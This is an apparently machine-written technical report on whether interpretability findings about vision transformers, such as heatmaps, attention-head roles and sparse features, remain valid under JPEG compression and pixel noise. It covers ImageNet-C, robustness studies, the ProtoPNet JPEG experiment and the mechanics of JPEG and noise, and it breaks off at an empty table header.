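# Testing whether interpretability findings about vision transformers survive JPEG compression and noise

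## Vision transformers, the findings made about them, and image corruptions

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and passes information between the vectors over many layers until one of them contains enough to identify what the image shows. It is an alternative to the older convolutional network, which slides small filters across the pixels. Researchers use interpretability methods to learn why such a model gives a particular answer. These methods produce findings, which are specific claims about the model, such as that it recognises zebras by their stripes.

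Researchers usually establish a finding on clean images, which here means images as the dataset supplies them. Images in practical use are often lower in quality. JPEG compression discards fine detail to save space, and camera sensors add noise, which is random error in the pixel values. Both are image corruptions, changes that lower the quality of an image but are not designed to fool the model. A finding that holds on clean images may not hold on corrupted ones.

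### One image through ViT-B/16

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard vision transformer. Its ViT-B/16 model ("B" for Base, 16 for the patch size) has 86 million parameters and is still commonly used in interpretability work.

The model divides a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 14 rows of 14 patches. Each of the 196 patches is 16 by 16 pixels and holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. A learned matrix maps those numbers to a vector called the patch token, which in this model also has length 768. The model adds a learned position embedding to each token, because the sequence would otherwise carry no information about where each patch was in the image. It then puts a class token, which starts out the same for every image, at the front of the sequence, so 197 vectors enter the first layer. The steps before that layer are linear,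 so noise added to a patch shifts its token by the matrix times the noise, whatever the patch shows, unless pixels reach pure black or white. Noise has less predictable effects inside the layers.

There are 12 layers, and each has an attention block followed by an MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron", a small ordinary network). The attention block contains 12 heads working in parallel. Each head computes three shorter vectors from every token, a query, a key and a value, and combines them by a formula that Paul and Chen (2021), in *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, write as

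$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(QK^{\top}/\sqrt{d}\right)V$$

where *d* is the length of the shorter vectors, here 64. The head compares each token's query with the keys of all 197 tokens. The softmax turns the comparisons into positive weights that sum to one, and the token receives the average of the values under those weights. One head therefore produces a table of 197 by 197 weights for one image, and the model has 144 heads. The MLP block moves nothing between tokens. It widens each token to 3,072 numbers, applies a nonlinear function and narrows the result to 768 again.

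Neither block overwrites the tokens; each adds its output to them. If $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks in layer $\ell$, and $z_0$ is the input to the first layer, then the state after the last layer is

$$z_{12}=z_0+\sum_{\ell=1}^{12}\left(a_\ell+m_\ell\right)$$

Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Each block or head adds one term to the sum, so it is natural to ask what a single one contributed. But deleting a term also changes the later terms, because every block takes the sum so far as its input.

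The final classifier, a single linear layer, takes only the class token and computes one score per class, 1,000 of them for the ImageNet dataset. The patches affect the answer only through what attention has carried into that token. Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, found that most of this transfer happens in the late layers, where the class token changes quickly and the patch tokens change little. In the early layers, the class token changes slowly. Removing attention between patches in the last blocks of a ViT-B/16 barely reduced accuracy, but removing it in the first blocks reduced accuracy severely.

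This layout is still in use. *DINOv3* (2025) introduced one of the strongest recent families of vision transformers, and *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) lists the DINOv3 base model with the same 12 layers, width of 768, 12 heads and 86 million parameters.

### Four kinds of finding

A heatmap scores how much each part of an image contributed to a model's prediction. *DAVE* (2026) proposes a heatmap method for vision transformers and shows maps of the same ImageNet photographs for ViT-B/16 and two DeiT models, which have the same layout but were trained differently. The maps often highlight similar regions centred on the object, but sometimes they highlight different cues. An example of a finding based on such heatmaps would be "this model recognises the bird by its head".

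*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) classifies two heatmap methods from 2017, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, as gradient-based, and treats attention-based methods for vision transformers as a separate family. A gradient here is the rate at which the class score changes as one pixel, or one number inside the model, increases.

- **Grad-CAM** takes the activations of one late layer together with the gradient of the class score with respect to them. It averages the gradient over all positions to get one weight per channel, adds up the channels with those weights and keeps the positive part, which on ViT-B/16 leaves one score for each of the 196 patches.
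- **Integrated Gradients** works on pixels. It blends from a reference image $x'$, often plain black, to the actual image $x$, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by how far each pixel has moved:

$$\phi_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\left(x'+\alpha(x-x')\right)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

- **Attention rollout** ignores the class score. It averages the heads in each layer, mixes in the identity matrix to stand for the residual connection, and multiplies the 12 resulting matrices together; the class token's row of the product is the map.

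Integrated Gradients scores add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, the difference in output between the image and the reference. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) discusses this property under the name completeness.

Corruption affects these heatmap methods at different steps. Integrated Gradients multiplies the gradient by the pixel difference between the image and a baseline, so noise changes the map directly, even where the gradient stays the same. Rollout changes only if the attention weights change, and it produces the same map for every class. Grad-CAM on a transformer spreads each score over a whole patch, so it has no pixel-level detail to lose. A changed heatmap is therefore weak evidence about the model unless one knows which method produced it.

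Findings about attention patterns describe where a head's weights fall. Dosovitskiy's team measured "attention distance", the average distance across the image that a head's weights span. According to Paul and Chen, the team found that some heads in the lower layers already attend to almost the whole image, whereas a convolutional filter at that depth would cover only a small neighbourhood.

The 768 numbers in a token's activation vector rarely mean anything individually, so researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on these vectors. An SAE is a small network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. For example, a hypothetical feature in layer 9 might be active on patches that show black and white stripes and on little else. This finding is about what activates the feature, and a claim that the feature also raises the score for "zebra" would need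 its own test.

A circuit is a subset of the model's components or connections thought to carry out one behaviour. In the invented example, two heads in the middle layers might gather evidence of stripes, a later head might copy it to the class token, and the rest of the model might contribute little to the "zebra" prediction. Researchers usually support such a claim with ablation (removing a component's contribution) or activation patching (replacing a component's activation with its activation on another image).

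Redundancy in vision transformers makes it harder to tell whether a component matters. Bhojanapalli and colleagues removed single blocks from trained models and found that removing almost any block except the first caused little loss of accuracy. Removing several attention layers reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of MLP layers. A component may therefore seem unimportant because others compensate for its removal. A test on clean images does not show whether they would still compensate on noisy ones.

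### ImageNet-C

ImageNet-C is a common benchmark for measuring robustness to image corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applying 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation images.

| Group | Corruption types |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
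| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each of the 15 corruption types comes at five levels of severity, which makes 75 corruptions. Applying them all to the 50,000 validation images produces 3.75 million test images. The benchmark is meant to measure average performance on corruptions that occur naturally, whereas adversarial robustness is worst-case performance over small changes computed against a particular model.

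The benchmark's summary score is the mean corruption error, or mCE. For each type *c*, one adds up the model's error rates over the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an early convolutional network:

$$CE_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over the 15 corruption types, in per cent, so AlexNet scores 100. Lower is better. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, scores 76.7 overall, 77 on JPEG compression and 80 on Gaussian noise.

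The ImageNet-C score combines results from mild and severe corruption, so it doesn't measure performance at any particular JPEG quality or noise level. Hendrycks and Dietterich also saved all the images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so the "Gaussian noise" images have slight JPEG damage too. Researchers who want to test how noise and compression separately affect explanations have to add the noise themselves.

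### How accuracy holds up

In 2021 several groups tested whether transformers withstand corruption better than convolutional networks. *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (Benz, Ham and colleagues, 2021) compares two models with nearly equal accuracy on clean images, ViT-B/16 and a ResNet-50 pretrained on a large set of hashtagged photographs. On ImageNet-C the transformer was almost seven points ahead. Paul and Chen reported an mCE of 45.45 for ViT-L/16, the next size up, and 58.27 for a convolutional network with more parameters. At the highest severity, their transformers did better on every type of corruption except contrast.

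The advantage of transformers on corrupted images depends on training data. When Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained models on ImageNet alone, ViT-L/16 reached 49.31% accuracy on corrupted images and a large ResNet (101x3) reached 53.36%. After pre-training on Google's in-house collection of 300 million images, the ViT led with 76.08% to the ResNet's 69.15%. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) tested dozens of models in one framework for *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* and still found transformers ahead overall, though they call the earlier findings on attention inconsistent. In their results, however, ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, beats a ViT-B/16 of about the same size and with the same pre-training data.

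| Model | Type | Clean images | ImageNet-C | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | 81.43% | 58.85% | Benz and colleagues |
| ResNet-50, hashtag pre-training | convolutional | 81.18% | 52.03% | Benz and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 76.13% | 39.17% | Benz and colleagues |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | 83.98% | 65.83% | Bhojanapalli and colleagues |
| ResNet-50x3 | convolutional | 84.10% | 59.87% | Bhojanapalli and colleagues |
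| ViT-B/16 | transformer | 78.02% | 51.35% | Wang and colleagues |
| ConvNeXt-B | convolutional | 85.52% | 63.17% | Wang and colleagues |

ViT-B/16 appears three times in the table, each time pre-trained on the larger ImageNet-21k, and its accuracy under corruption ranges from 51% to 66%. Some of this spread comes from differences in set-up, since Bhojanapalli and colleagues used mostly 384-pixel images and averaged over 19 corruption types instead of the standard 15. But the name "ViT-B/16" specifies only the architecture, so two models with that name can have different trained weights, and an interpretability result on one may not carry over to the other.

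The best current models do far better. *DINOv3* reports that its largest transformer was the most robust on ImageNet-C of the models it compares, scoring 19.6, which is apparently a corruption error, where lower is better. The best model in the comparison by Wang and colleagues scored 28.59. But the DINOv3 model has 7 billion parameters, roughly eighty times as many as ViT-B/16, and small transformers still do poorly. *Later Is Better* (2026) tested two of them, DeiT-S and ViT-S, at the highest severity on two newer corruption suites, while reducing the number of tokens to save computation. Average accuracy was 47–51% on one suite and 41–43% on the other.

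If ViT-B/16's accuracy falls from 81.43% to 58.85%, then on average the top predicted class has changed on at least 22.6% of the images. The retention rate, the share of images whose top class stays the same, is therefore at most 77.4%. When the top class changes, a heatmap for it explains a different prediction, so there is little reason to expect the same map.

### What researchers have measured less

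In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich warned that small perturbations that easily change a model's response could also destabilise the optimisation procedures used in feature visualisation and in some explanations of model decisions. Most later work measured accuracy. ImageNet-C has become a standard benchmark, as *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) notes. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites an evaluation that tested 84 versions of CLIP, a model that links images with text, on ten types of corruption. The survey by Wang and colleagues covers research from 2012 to 2024 and considers only predictions.

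Studies of explanations more often test something other than JPEG compression or noise. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) tests geometric changes such as flips, and raises a stability score for ViT-B/16 heatmaps from 0.14 to 0.27 by changing how the model is trained. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution* is, as its title indicates, about changes designed to do harm. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) uses JPEG, but only to measure how complex a heatmap is by how well it compresses. *DAVE* is closer to the question of this report because it analyzes sensitivity to noise on its three transformers.

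The 2021 study by Bhojanapalli and colleagues reports accuracy on 95 distinct corruptions and what happens inside the same family of models when attention between patches stops. The attention experiment used the ordinary validation images, so the study doesn't show whether ViT-B/16 can still do without attention between patches in its last blocks when the image is noisy.

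## What it would mean for a finding to hold up

Suppose someone repeats the attention experiment of Bhojanapalli and colleagues on noisy images and finds that ViT-B/16 now needs attention between patches in its last blocks. Whether the 2021 finding has failed depends on how one interprets it. A general claim that the model doesn't need late attention would be false, but the result for clean images would still be true, and the method of cutting the connections and counting the errors would have worked both times.

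People who call a finding "robust" may have any of these claims in mind:

- **Stability:** the explanation of an image stays about the same when someone corrupts the image.
- **Role:** the component or feature that the finding names still does the same job in the model.
- **Faithfulness:** the method still describes correctly what the model computes, even if the description has changed.

Faithfulness is the hardest to define. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) compares the definitions in use. For heatmaps, they generally involve changing the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important and measuring how much the output changes. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) applied such a test to a fraud detector, which uses transaction records rather than images. The test replaces the five features that an explanation ranks highest with their median values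 and scores the transaction again. If the score barely changes, the explanation ranked the wrong features highest. Ozechi concludes that explanations can keep a stable structure without being faithful.

### One attention head under noise

A hypothetical finding about ViT-B/16 might be that head 5 in layer 8 detects animal faces. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Fine-Tuned Vision Transformers on Distorted Images* (2025) makes real claims of this kind. It examines a transformer's attention maps on spectrograms, which are pictures of a signal's frequencies over time, and reports that one head in layer 2 detects left edges and one in layer 6 detects a chirp (a signal that sweeps in frequency).

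The evidence for the invented finding comes from a photograph of a beagle. A heatmap marks the dog's face, and removing the attention head's contribution lowers the score for "beagle". A tester adds noise to the photograph, and the model still classifies it as a beagle. Three things might have happened inside the model.

The heatmap still marks the dog's face, but the noise has destroyed the detail around the eyes and muzzle, and the model now recognises the dog by the outline of its body. Removing the attention head or blanking out the face no longer affects the prediction. The head has therefore lost its role, and the heatmap is wrong even though it is stable. The heatmap method may mark high-contrast regions whether or not the model uses them.

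Alternatively, the head may work as before, and removing it may lower the score as much as it did on the clean photograph, but the heatmap may have broken up into specks all over the background, as can happen with Integrated Gradients. If blanking out the specks doesn't change the score, only the claim about the head's role has survived.

Alternatively, the model may have switched to the outline of the body, so that the head no longer contributes, and the heatmap may have moved to the outline too. In that case, blanking out the outline makes the score drop sharply. The heatmap method would do poorly on a stability measure, even though it described the model correctly on both images.

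### Why success on clean images can mislead

A finding may fit only the examples a researcher chose. Researchers often name a neuron or a feature after the inputs that activate it most. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) tested this practice on the language model BERT with sentences from four collections. The top sentences for neuron 221 in the last layer looked like good evidence for different meanings, depending on the collection. In questions from the website Quora, they were about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages they were about dated events, and in novels they were about people taking things out of bags and pockets.

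Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the top-ten lists for neurons, 82% of the lists for random directions in the activation space, and 14% of the lists of randomly drawn sentences. A clear pattern among the top examples is therefore poor evidence that the model uses that neuron for that concept. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that this happens because each dataset occupies its own region of the space and neighbouring sentences resemble each other, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction will have something in common. They advise testing on several datasets.

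The same percentages may not apply to patches of photographs, but clean ImageNet pictures are also just one collection. If the clean patches that activate a sparse feature most strongly all show stripes, the feature might still respond to something else in compressed pictures, and looking at more clean patches would not reveal it.

A finding may also rest on something that often appears with the object. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) show an image-model circuit for "African crocodile" that includes a neuron for birds. The circuit found depends on the example images used, and when they repeated the search on random subsets of those images, the bird neuron was unstable while a neuron for teeth stayed in the circuit. If crocodiles and birds often appear together in photographs, testing on more such photographs will not expose the mistake. Noise may not expose it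 either, unless it damages the bird more than the crocodile.

The remaining problem is harder to notice because the interpretation can pass a quantitative check. Many interpretations describe a simplified version of the model, and Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested how far such versions can be trusted. They trained two-layer transformers to predict closing brackets in nested strings with 20 types of bracket. Then they simplified the second attention layer, for example by projecting its queries and keys onto the few directions that account for most of their variation on 1,000 training strings, and counted how often the simplified and original models made the same prediction.

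With as few as four directions, the simplified version agreed with the original model on nearly 100% of predictions for familiar bracket structures. On unfamiliar structures, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version's predictions differed considerably. Someone who had studied only the simplified version would have expected the model to fail where it succeeded. Another simplification, which gives all attention to the single best-matching token, did slightly better than the original on strings with deeper nesting than in training.

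Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer models trained on Java code. When they simplified one attention head that helps to copy earlier words, the simplified model agreed with the original on 75% of repeated words in Java, but on as few as 61% in unfamiliar programming languages. More deeply nested Java produced no clear gap, so unfamiliar input doesn't always make a simplified model match the original less closely.

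A simplified version of a model may keep the features that vary most in the data used to fit it and drop weaker ones that the model needs in unusual cases. Fitting it on a wider range of data might make it match the original model more closely. Early research on the retina had a similar limitation because it used simple bars and grids as stimuli. Some retinal neurons respond only to an object that moves differently from its background, so those experiments could not have revealed what these neurons do.

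That study used small language models and simplified one component at a time. The same concern applies to vision transformers, because a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction is also an approximation of the original activations. If researchers fit and check the autoencoder only on clean images, a good match on those images is weak evidence of a good match on noisy ones.

### The ProtoPNet JPEG experiment

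Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed with JPEG compression how a plausible explanation can hide what a network relies on. Their subject was ProtoPNet, a convolutional network that is supposed to explain itself. It learns a set of prototypes, ten per class here, each tied to a patch of a training image, and it classifies a new image by how closely its parts match them. A user can then see that the network found this bird's head similar to that bird's head. If $z_k$ is the network's vector for position $k$ in the image and $p_l$ is a prototype, the similarity score is

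$$s(z_k,p_l)=\log\frac{\lVert z_k-p_l\rVert_2+1}{\lVert z_k-p_l\rVert_2+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. The score is near zero when the vectors are far apart and grows as they approach each other. Each prototype counts with its best score anywhere in the image.

The dataset, CUB-200-2011, has 200 classes of birds. Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 at random, compressed the training images of those classes at JPEG quality 20 and left the other 100 classes alone. They trained three ProtoPNets, each with a different convolutional backbone. Then they took a test image from a compressed class, compressed it the same way, checked that the network classified it correctly, and noted which prototype scored highest. They then gave the network the uncompressed image and looked at the same prototype again.

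In the examples shown, compressing the image of the bird lowered the score sharply, although the two versions look much the same to a person. The score dropped by different amounts for different prototypes, which changed their ranking, so the prototypes that best matched the compressed image were generally not the ones that best matched the original.

Accuracy on the whole test set shows how much the networks had come to depend on the artefacts.

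| Training images | Test images | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All original | All original | 75.75% | 79.58% | 76.39% |
| 100 classes compressed | Same 100 classes compressed | 80.19% | 82.14% | 81.08% |
| 100 classes compressed | All original | 44.75% | 46.12% | 49.60% |
| Each image compressed with 50% probability | Same 100 classes compressed | 74.70% | 76.58% | 74.59% |
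| Each image compressed with 50% probability | All original | 76.32% | 77.70% | 76.30% |

Compressing the images of half the classes raised accuracy above that of ordinary training, presumably because the network could use the artefacts to tell which half a bird belonged to. When the test images had no artefacts, accuracy fell by 31 to 36 points. Only half of the test images had changed, so if the two halves are of equal size, accuracy on the affected classes must have fallen by about 63 to 72 points. Yet the explanation of a compressed photograph had matched a patch of the bird to a patch of another bird, with no sign that the match depended on JPEG artefacts.

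Randomly compressing training images from every class removed the shortcut. The prototype scores then became much less erratic, though the problem did not disappear.

The 2021 experiment used convolutional prototype networks, not transformers. For the affected classes, the model had seen compressed images in training, the reverse of most tests of this kind. The experiment is strong evidence that an explanation can fail to reveal a planted cue. It is much weaker evidence about whether findings from an ordinarily trained model hold up when images are compressed after training. The accuracy figures are more reliable than the score drops, which come from selected examples where the effect appeared.

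In a companion experiment, the same team computed tiny perturbations designed to shift a prototype's best match to the wrong place, for instance from a bird's head to its stomach. Across 200 correctly classified images, the attack moved the best match for at least one of the five leading prototypes in 99.5% of cases for ResNet-18 and 93% for ResNet-34. These perturbations were adversarial, and random sensor noise may not have the same effect.

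### What a failure on corrupted images proves

There is a good case against treating every such failure as a refutation. A model may compute differently on degraded images, so a finding that fails on them can still be true of clean ones. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a decision tree that first checks whether a feature is above or below a threshold. Two inputs with values of 2.99 and 3.01 go down different branches, which may use entirely different features, so a correct explanation has to differ between them.

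Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argue that whether an explanation should include noisy pixels that affect the output depends on the explanation's purpose. An engineer debugging the model needs to know about those pixels, whereas someone studying the underlying phenomenon needs to know which parts of the input the model uses consistently. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) likewise treats instability as a fault in some settings and a desired property in others.

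Small models, at least, can change their computation on unfamiliar inputs. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets. The training strings fitted two rules equally well, one that counts brackets and one that checks their nesting. They then tested the models on strings where the rules disagree. Some one-layer models used neither rule on the new strings and judged them by the first symbol alone, which would have caused many errors on familiar strings.

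Of the attention heads that tracked nesting errors on familiar strings, 77% still did so on the new ones. But within one common type, a quarter of the heads switched from favouring correctly nested positions to favouring the errors. Replacing all attention with uniform attention reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but changed it substantially on the new strings. The two effects correlated at just 0.24. Li and colleagues suspect that backup mechanisms compensate for the loss on familiar data and become unreliable elsewhere. Backup mechanisms in vision transformers may be just as unreliable on noisy images.

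This supports the objection, but it also limits the value of a clean-image result. The claim "Head 5 in layer 8 detects animal faces" doesn't specify a range of images, so readers will take it to apply to any photograph they give the model. If the head stops detecting animal faces at moderate noise, that claim is false, however accurate the measurements were. A narrower claim about clean photographs would still be true. But an author cannot fairly publish the broad claim and retreat to the narrow one after the test, because then no result could count against the finding.

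The objection also gets weaker as the corruption gets milder. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, accept that an explanation should change when the model responds to a change in the input. But they expect a faithful explanation to hardly change when the model hardly responds. That is a reasonable default for light compression that barely changes any of the class scores. It is not guaranteed, since the beagle kept its label while the model switched from using its face to using its outline. Only interventions on the model can settle which explanation of a failure is right.

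Clean-image findings can still be useful for prediction when the mechanism changes. In the bracket experiments, heads that tracked nesting on familiar strings predicted which models would apply the nesting rule to new ones. Yet removing the attention patterns of one type of these heads made the models follow the rule better. Those patterns were a good sign that a model would follow the rule, but they didn't help it do so. A finding can therefore predict a model's behavior correctly and still be wrong about the head's role.

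### Writing a claim that names its range

There is little theory to help decide how far a finding should extend. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) argues that the field has no coherent account of when a claim about one language model's mechanism carries over to another, and there is hardly a better account of when claims carry over from clean images to corrupted ones. Researchers therefore have to state the range of conditions a finding is meant to cover and test it across that range.

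In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) examined 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the method supports. The exact share is uncertain because language models did much of the grading and agreed only moderately about how strong a given wording was. In one recurring pattern, which fits the invented head exactly, an attention map shows an association and researchers then write that the head "performs" a task. The paper includes a checklist for authors to state what they measured, what kind of evidence it is, which alternatives remain open and what they varied, ending with the line "This applies to: (and not beyond)".

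For the head in layer 8, a claim that someone could test might read:

> In this ViT-B/16 checkpoint, on ImageNet validation photographs of dogs, replacing the output of head 5 in layer 8 with its average lowers the correct breed's score more than doing the same to any other head in that layer. This holds on clean images and on copies at JPEG quality 50 or higher, including copies where compression changed the model's top class.

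The reworded claim covers only one ViT-B/16 checkpoint. It uses "lowers the score" instead of "detects" because the experiment measures the effect on the score. It does not cover noise, cats or JPEG quality 20. A single run at quality 50 could refute the second sentence without refuting the part about clean images. The claim also concerns only the head's role. An author who believes that the heatmap stays the same, or stays faithful, needs a separate sentence and a separate measurement for each.

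The best guide to which compression and noise levels to test is where people will use the finding. If the photographs come from an app that saves them at JPEG quality 75, the finding has to hold at quality 75. Testing some way below that shows how much more compression it can take before it no longer holds.

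## Applying JPEG compression and noise

Whether a finding holds "at JPEG quality 50 or higher" can depend on which program compressed the images. Ehrlich, Davis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Analyzing and Mitigating JPEG Compression Defects in Deep Learning* that the quality number is not part of the JPEG standard, so two programs can compress the same photograph differently at quality 50. The word "noise" is even vaguer. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), one recent study of explanations uses noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, and another uses as little as 0.016.

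### What JPEG does to a photograph

The encoder first converts each pixel from red, green and blue into one brightness value (luminance) and two colour values (chrominance). It then usually halves the height and width of the two colour channels, because people notice fine detail in brightness more than in colour. The widely used libjpeg library does this by default, according to *jcparam.c* in Debian's copy of its source code.

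Next, the encoder cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values, subtracts 128 from every value and applies a discrete cosine transform. The transform rewrites the block as a sum of 64 fixed wave patterns. If $f(x,y)$ are the shifted values, the coefficient of the pattern with horizontal frequency *u* and vertical frequency *v* is

$$F(u,v)=\tfrac14\,C(u)\,C(v)\sum_{x=0}^{7}\sum_{y=0}^{7}f(x,y)\cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{16}\cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{16}$$

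where $C(0)=1/\sqrt2$ and $C$ is 1 for every other frequency. $F(0,0)$ is eight times the average of the block, and the coefficients with high *u* and *v* carry the fine detail. Up to this point the encoder has lost little except colour detail.

Most of the loss comes from rounding. The encoder divides each coefficient by a number called the quantisation step and rounds the result to a whole number. The decoder can only multiply that whole number by the step again. libjpeg works out the step from a base value *b*, which it looks up in a table, and the quality *Q*:

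$$S=\begin{cases}\lfloor 5000/Q\rfloor & Q<50\\ 200-2Q & Q\ge 50\end{cases}\qquad \text{step}=\left\lfloor\frac{b\,S+50}{100}\right\rfloor$$

The JPEG encoder keeps each quantization step between 1 and 255. The base steps for luminance range from 10 for some coarse patterns to 121 for a fine one, so JPEG rounds fine detail most coarsely.

A coefficient of 37 with a base value of 16 has a quantization step of 20 at quality 40. The encoder divides 37 by 20 and rounds the result, 1.85, to 2, which the decoder restores as 2 × 20 = 40. At quality 10 the step is 80, so 37 ÷ 80 rounds to 0 and the coefficient's pattern disappears from the block.

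| Quality | S | Step | 37 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 20 | 3 | 36 |
| 75 | 50 | 8 | 40 |
| 50 | 100 | 16 | 32 |
| 40 | 125 | 20 | 40 |
| 25 | 200 | 32 | 32 |
| 10 | 500 | 80 | 0 |

This coefficient is closer to its true value at quality 40 than at quality 50. Such reversals mostly average out over a whole image, but a single heatmap might still change more at the higher quality, so comparing one image at two qualities gives only weak evidence of a trend.

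The block's average brightness also has a base value of 16, which becomes a step of 80 at quality 10. The average can then only take values 10 apart on the usual scale of 0 to 255, so smooth areas break up into visible squares. Textured areas such as grass can lose nearly all their fine patterns, whereas evenly lit sky has few to lose. JPEG damage therefore depends on what each patch shows, while Gaussian noise has the same strength everywhere except where pixel values are clipped at black or white.

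Compression is a natural test of findings about fine detail. In *Exploring Compositionality in Vision Transformers using Wavelet Representations*, Purushottamdas, Nayak and colleagues (2025) split ImageNet photographs into a coarse version and three images of fine horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail. They found that in ViT-B and ViT-L, a weighted sum of the final class tokens for the four parts approximates the class token for the whole photograph if the weights are learned. They report that this still holds when the photographs are compressed or noisy.

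### Where the blocks fall on the patches

If the tester compresses an image at ViT-B/16's input size of 224 pixels, each 16-pixel patch holds exactly four luminance blocks and one block from each colour channel. A colour block covers 16 by 16 pixels because JPEG has halved the colour channels' width and height. *RGB no more* (2022) uses this alignment to feed JPEG coefficients to a vision transformer without decoding them to pixels. Each patch then takes 256 luminance coefficients and 128 colour coefficients, half as many numbers as the 768 in an ordinary patch.

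Some versions of CLIP use 14-pixel patches, which do not line up with JPEG's 8-pixel luminance blocks. Patch and block edges coincide only every 56 pixels, and a patch can overlap four, six or nine blocks. Some tokens therefore mix rounding errors from more blocks than others do.

Compressing before resizing also misaligns the JPEG blocks with the model's patches. For example, the usual preprocessing shrinks a 500 by 375 pixel photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels, then crops out the central 224 by 224. Each 8-pixel block shrinks to about 5.5 pixels, so block edges fall at different places in different patches. If the tester compresses after shrinking but before cropping, the blocks stay aligned in a square image, because the crop removes 16 pixels, or two blocks, from each side.

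Nobody seems to have shown that alignment with the JPEG grid matters for explanations of vision transformers. The nearest evidence on JPEG concerns convolutional networks. *Training CNNs in Presence of JPEG Compression* (2020) compares aligned and misaligned image patches. Misalignment made no systematic difference to image classification, but alignment was essential for good accuracy in forensic tasks such as identifying the camera model. This makes sense if forensic networks depend on pixel-level traces and classifiers mostly on visible objects.

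*Grid2Matrix* (2026) uses grids of coloured cells on 512-pixel images to test what vision transformers retain when they serve as image encoders in vision-language models. Cells that lay more fully inside one 16-pixel patch were easier to recover than cells that crossed patch edges, so two grids of nearly the same density could give quite different accuracy. By analogy, the alignment of JPEG blocks with patches could plausibly matter too, but the result does not show this, because the cells are part of the image's content rather than damage from compression.

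A tester can check whether the alignment of JPEG blocks with the model's patches affects a finding. Adding a 4-pixel border to the top and left of each image before compression, then cropping it off afterwards, shifts every block edge by four pixels. If the finding holds up equally well on the shifted and unshifted copies, alignment probably doesn't matter for it.

### Gaussian, shot, impulse and speckle noise

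The formulas below follow the ImageNet-C code, an adapted copy of which is included in the library yamle. They use pixel values *x* between 0 and 1, and "clip" means that values below 0 become 0 and values above 1 become 1. Random values are drawn independently for each pixel and colour channel.

- **Gaussian noise** adds a random number of the same typical size everywhere: $x'=\text{clip}(x+\sigma n)$, where *n* comes from a standard normal distribution.
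- **Shot noise** imitates the counting of light particles: $x'=\text{clip}(k/c)$, where *k* is a Poisson count with mean $cx$. Its standard deviation before clipping is $\sqrt{x/c}$, so a smaller *c* means more noise.
- **Impulse noise** replaces a share *p* of the values with 0 or 1 and leaves the rest alone.
- **Speckle noise** grows in proportion to brightness: $x'=\text{clip}(x+\sigma xn)$.

Hendrycks and Dietterich link Gaussian noise to low light, shot noise to the discrete nature of light, and impulse noise to bit errors. Speckle noise is not among the 15 standard corruptions in their benchmark but is included as an extra.

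The choice among Gaussian, shot and speckle noise can affect a heatmap even when the model behaves the same way. Shot and speckle noise leave a black pixel black, but Gaussian noise can brighten it. If Integrated Gradients uses a black reference image, every black pixel gets a score of exactly zero because it matches the reference. Of the three, only Gaussian noise can therefore produce nonzero scores in a black background.

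At a standard deviation of 0.38, clipping also turns about 19% of mid-grey values pure black or white. Black pixels can only become brighter, so their average rises to about 0.15, and white pixels darken by the same amount. Strong clipped noise therefore makes the picture grainy and lowers its contrast, and either change may be the reason a finding fails.

### How far the settings differ between studies

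The values in the next table apply to images larger than 64 pixels.

| ImageNet-C severity | JPEG quality | Gaussian σ | Shot *c* | Impulse *p* | Speckle σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
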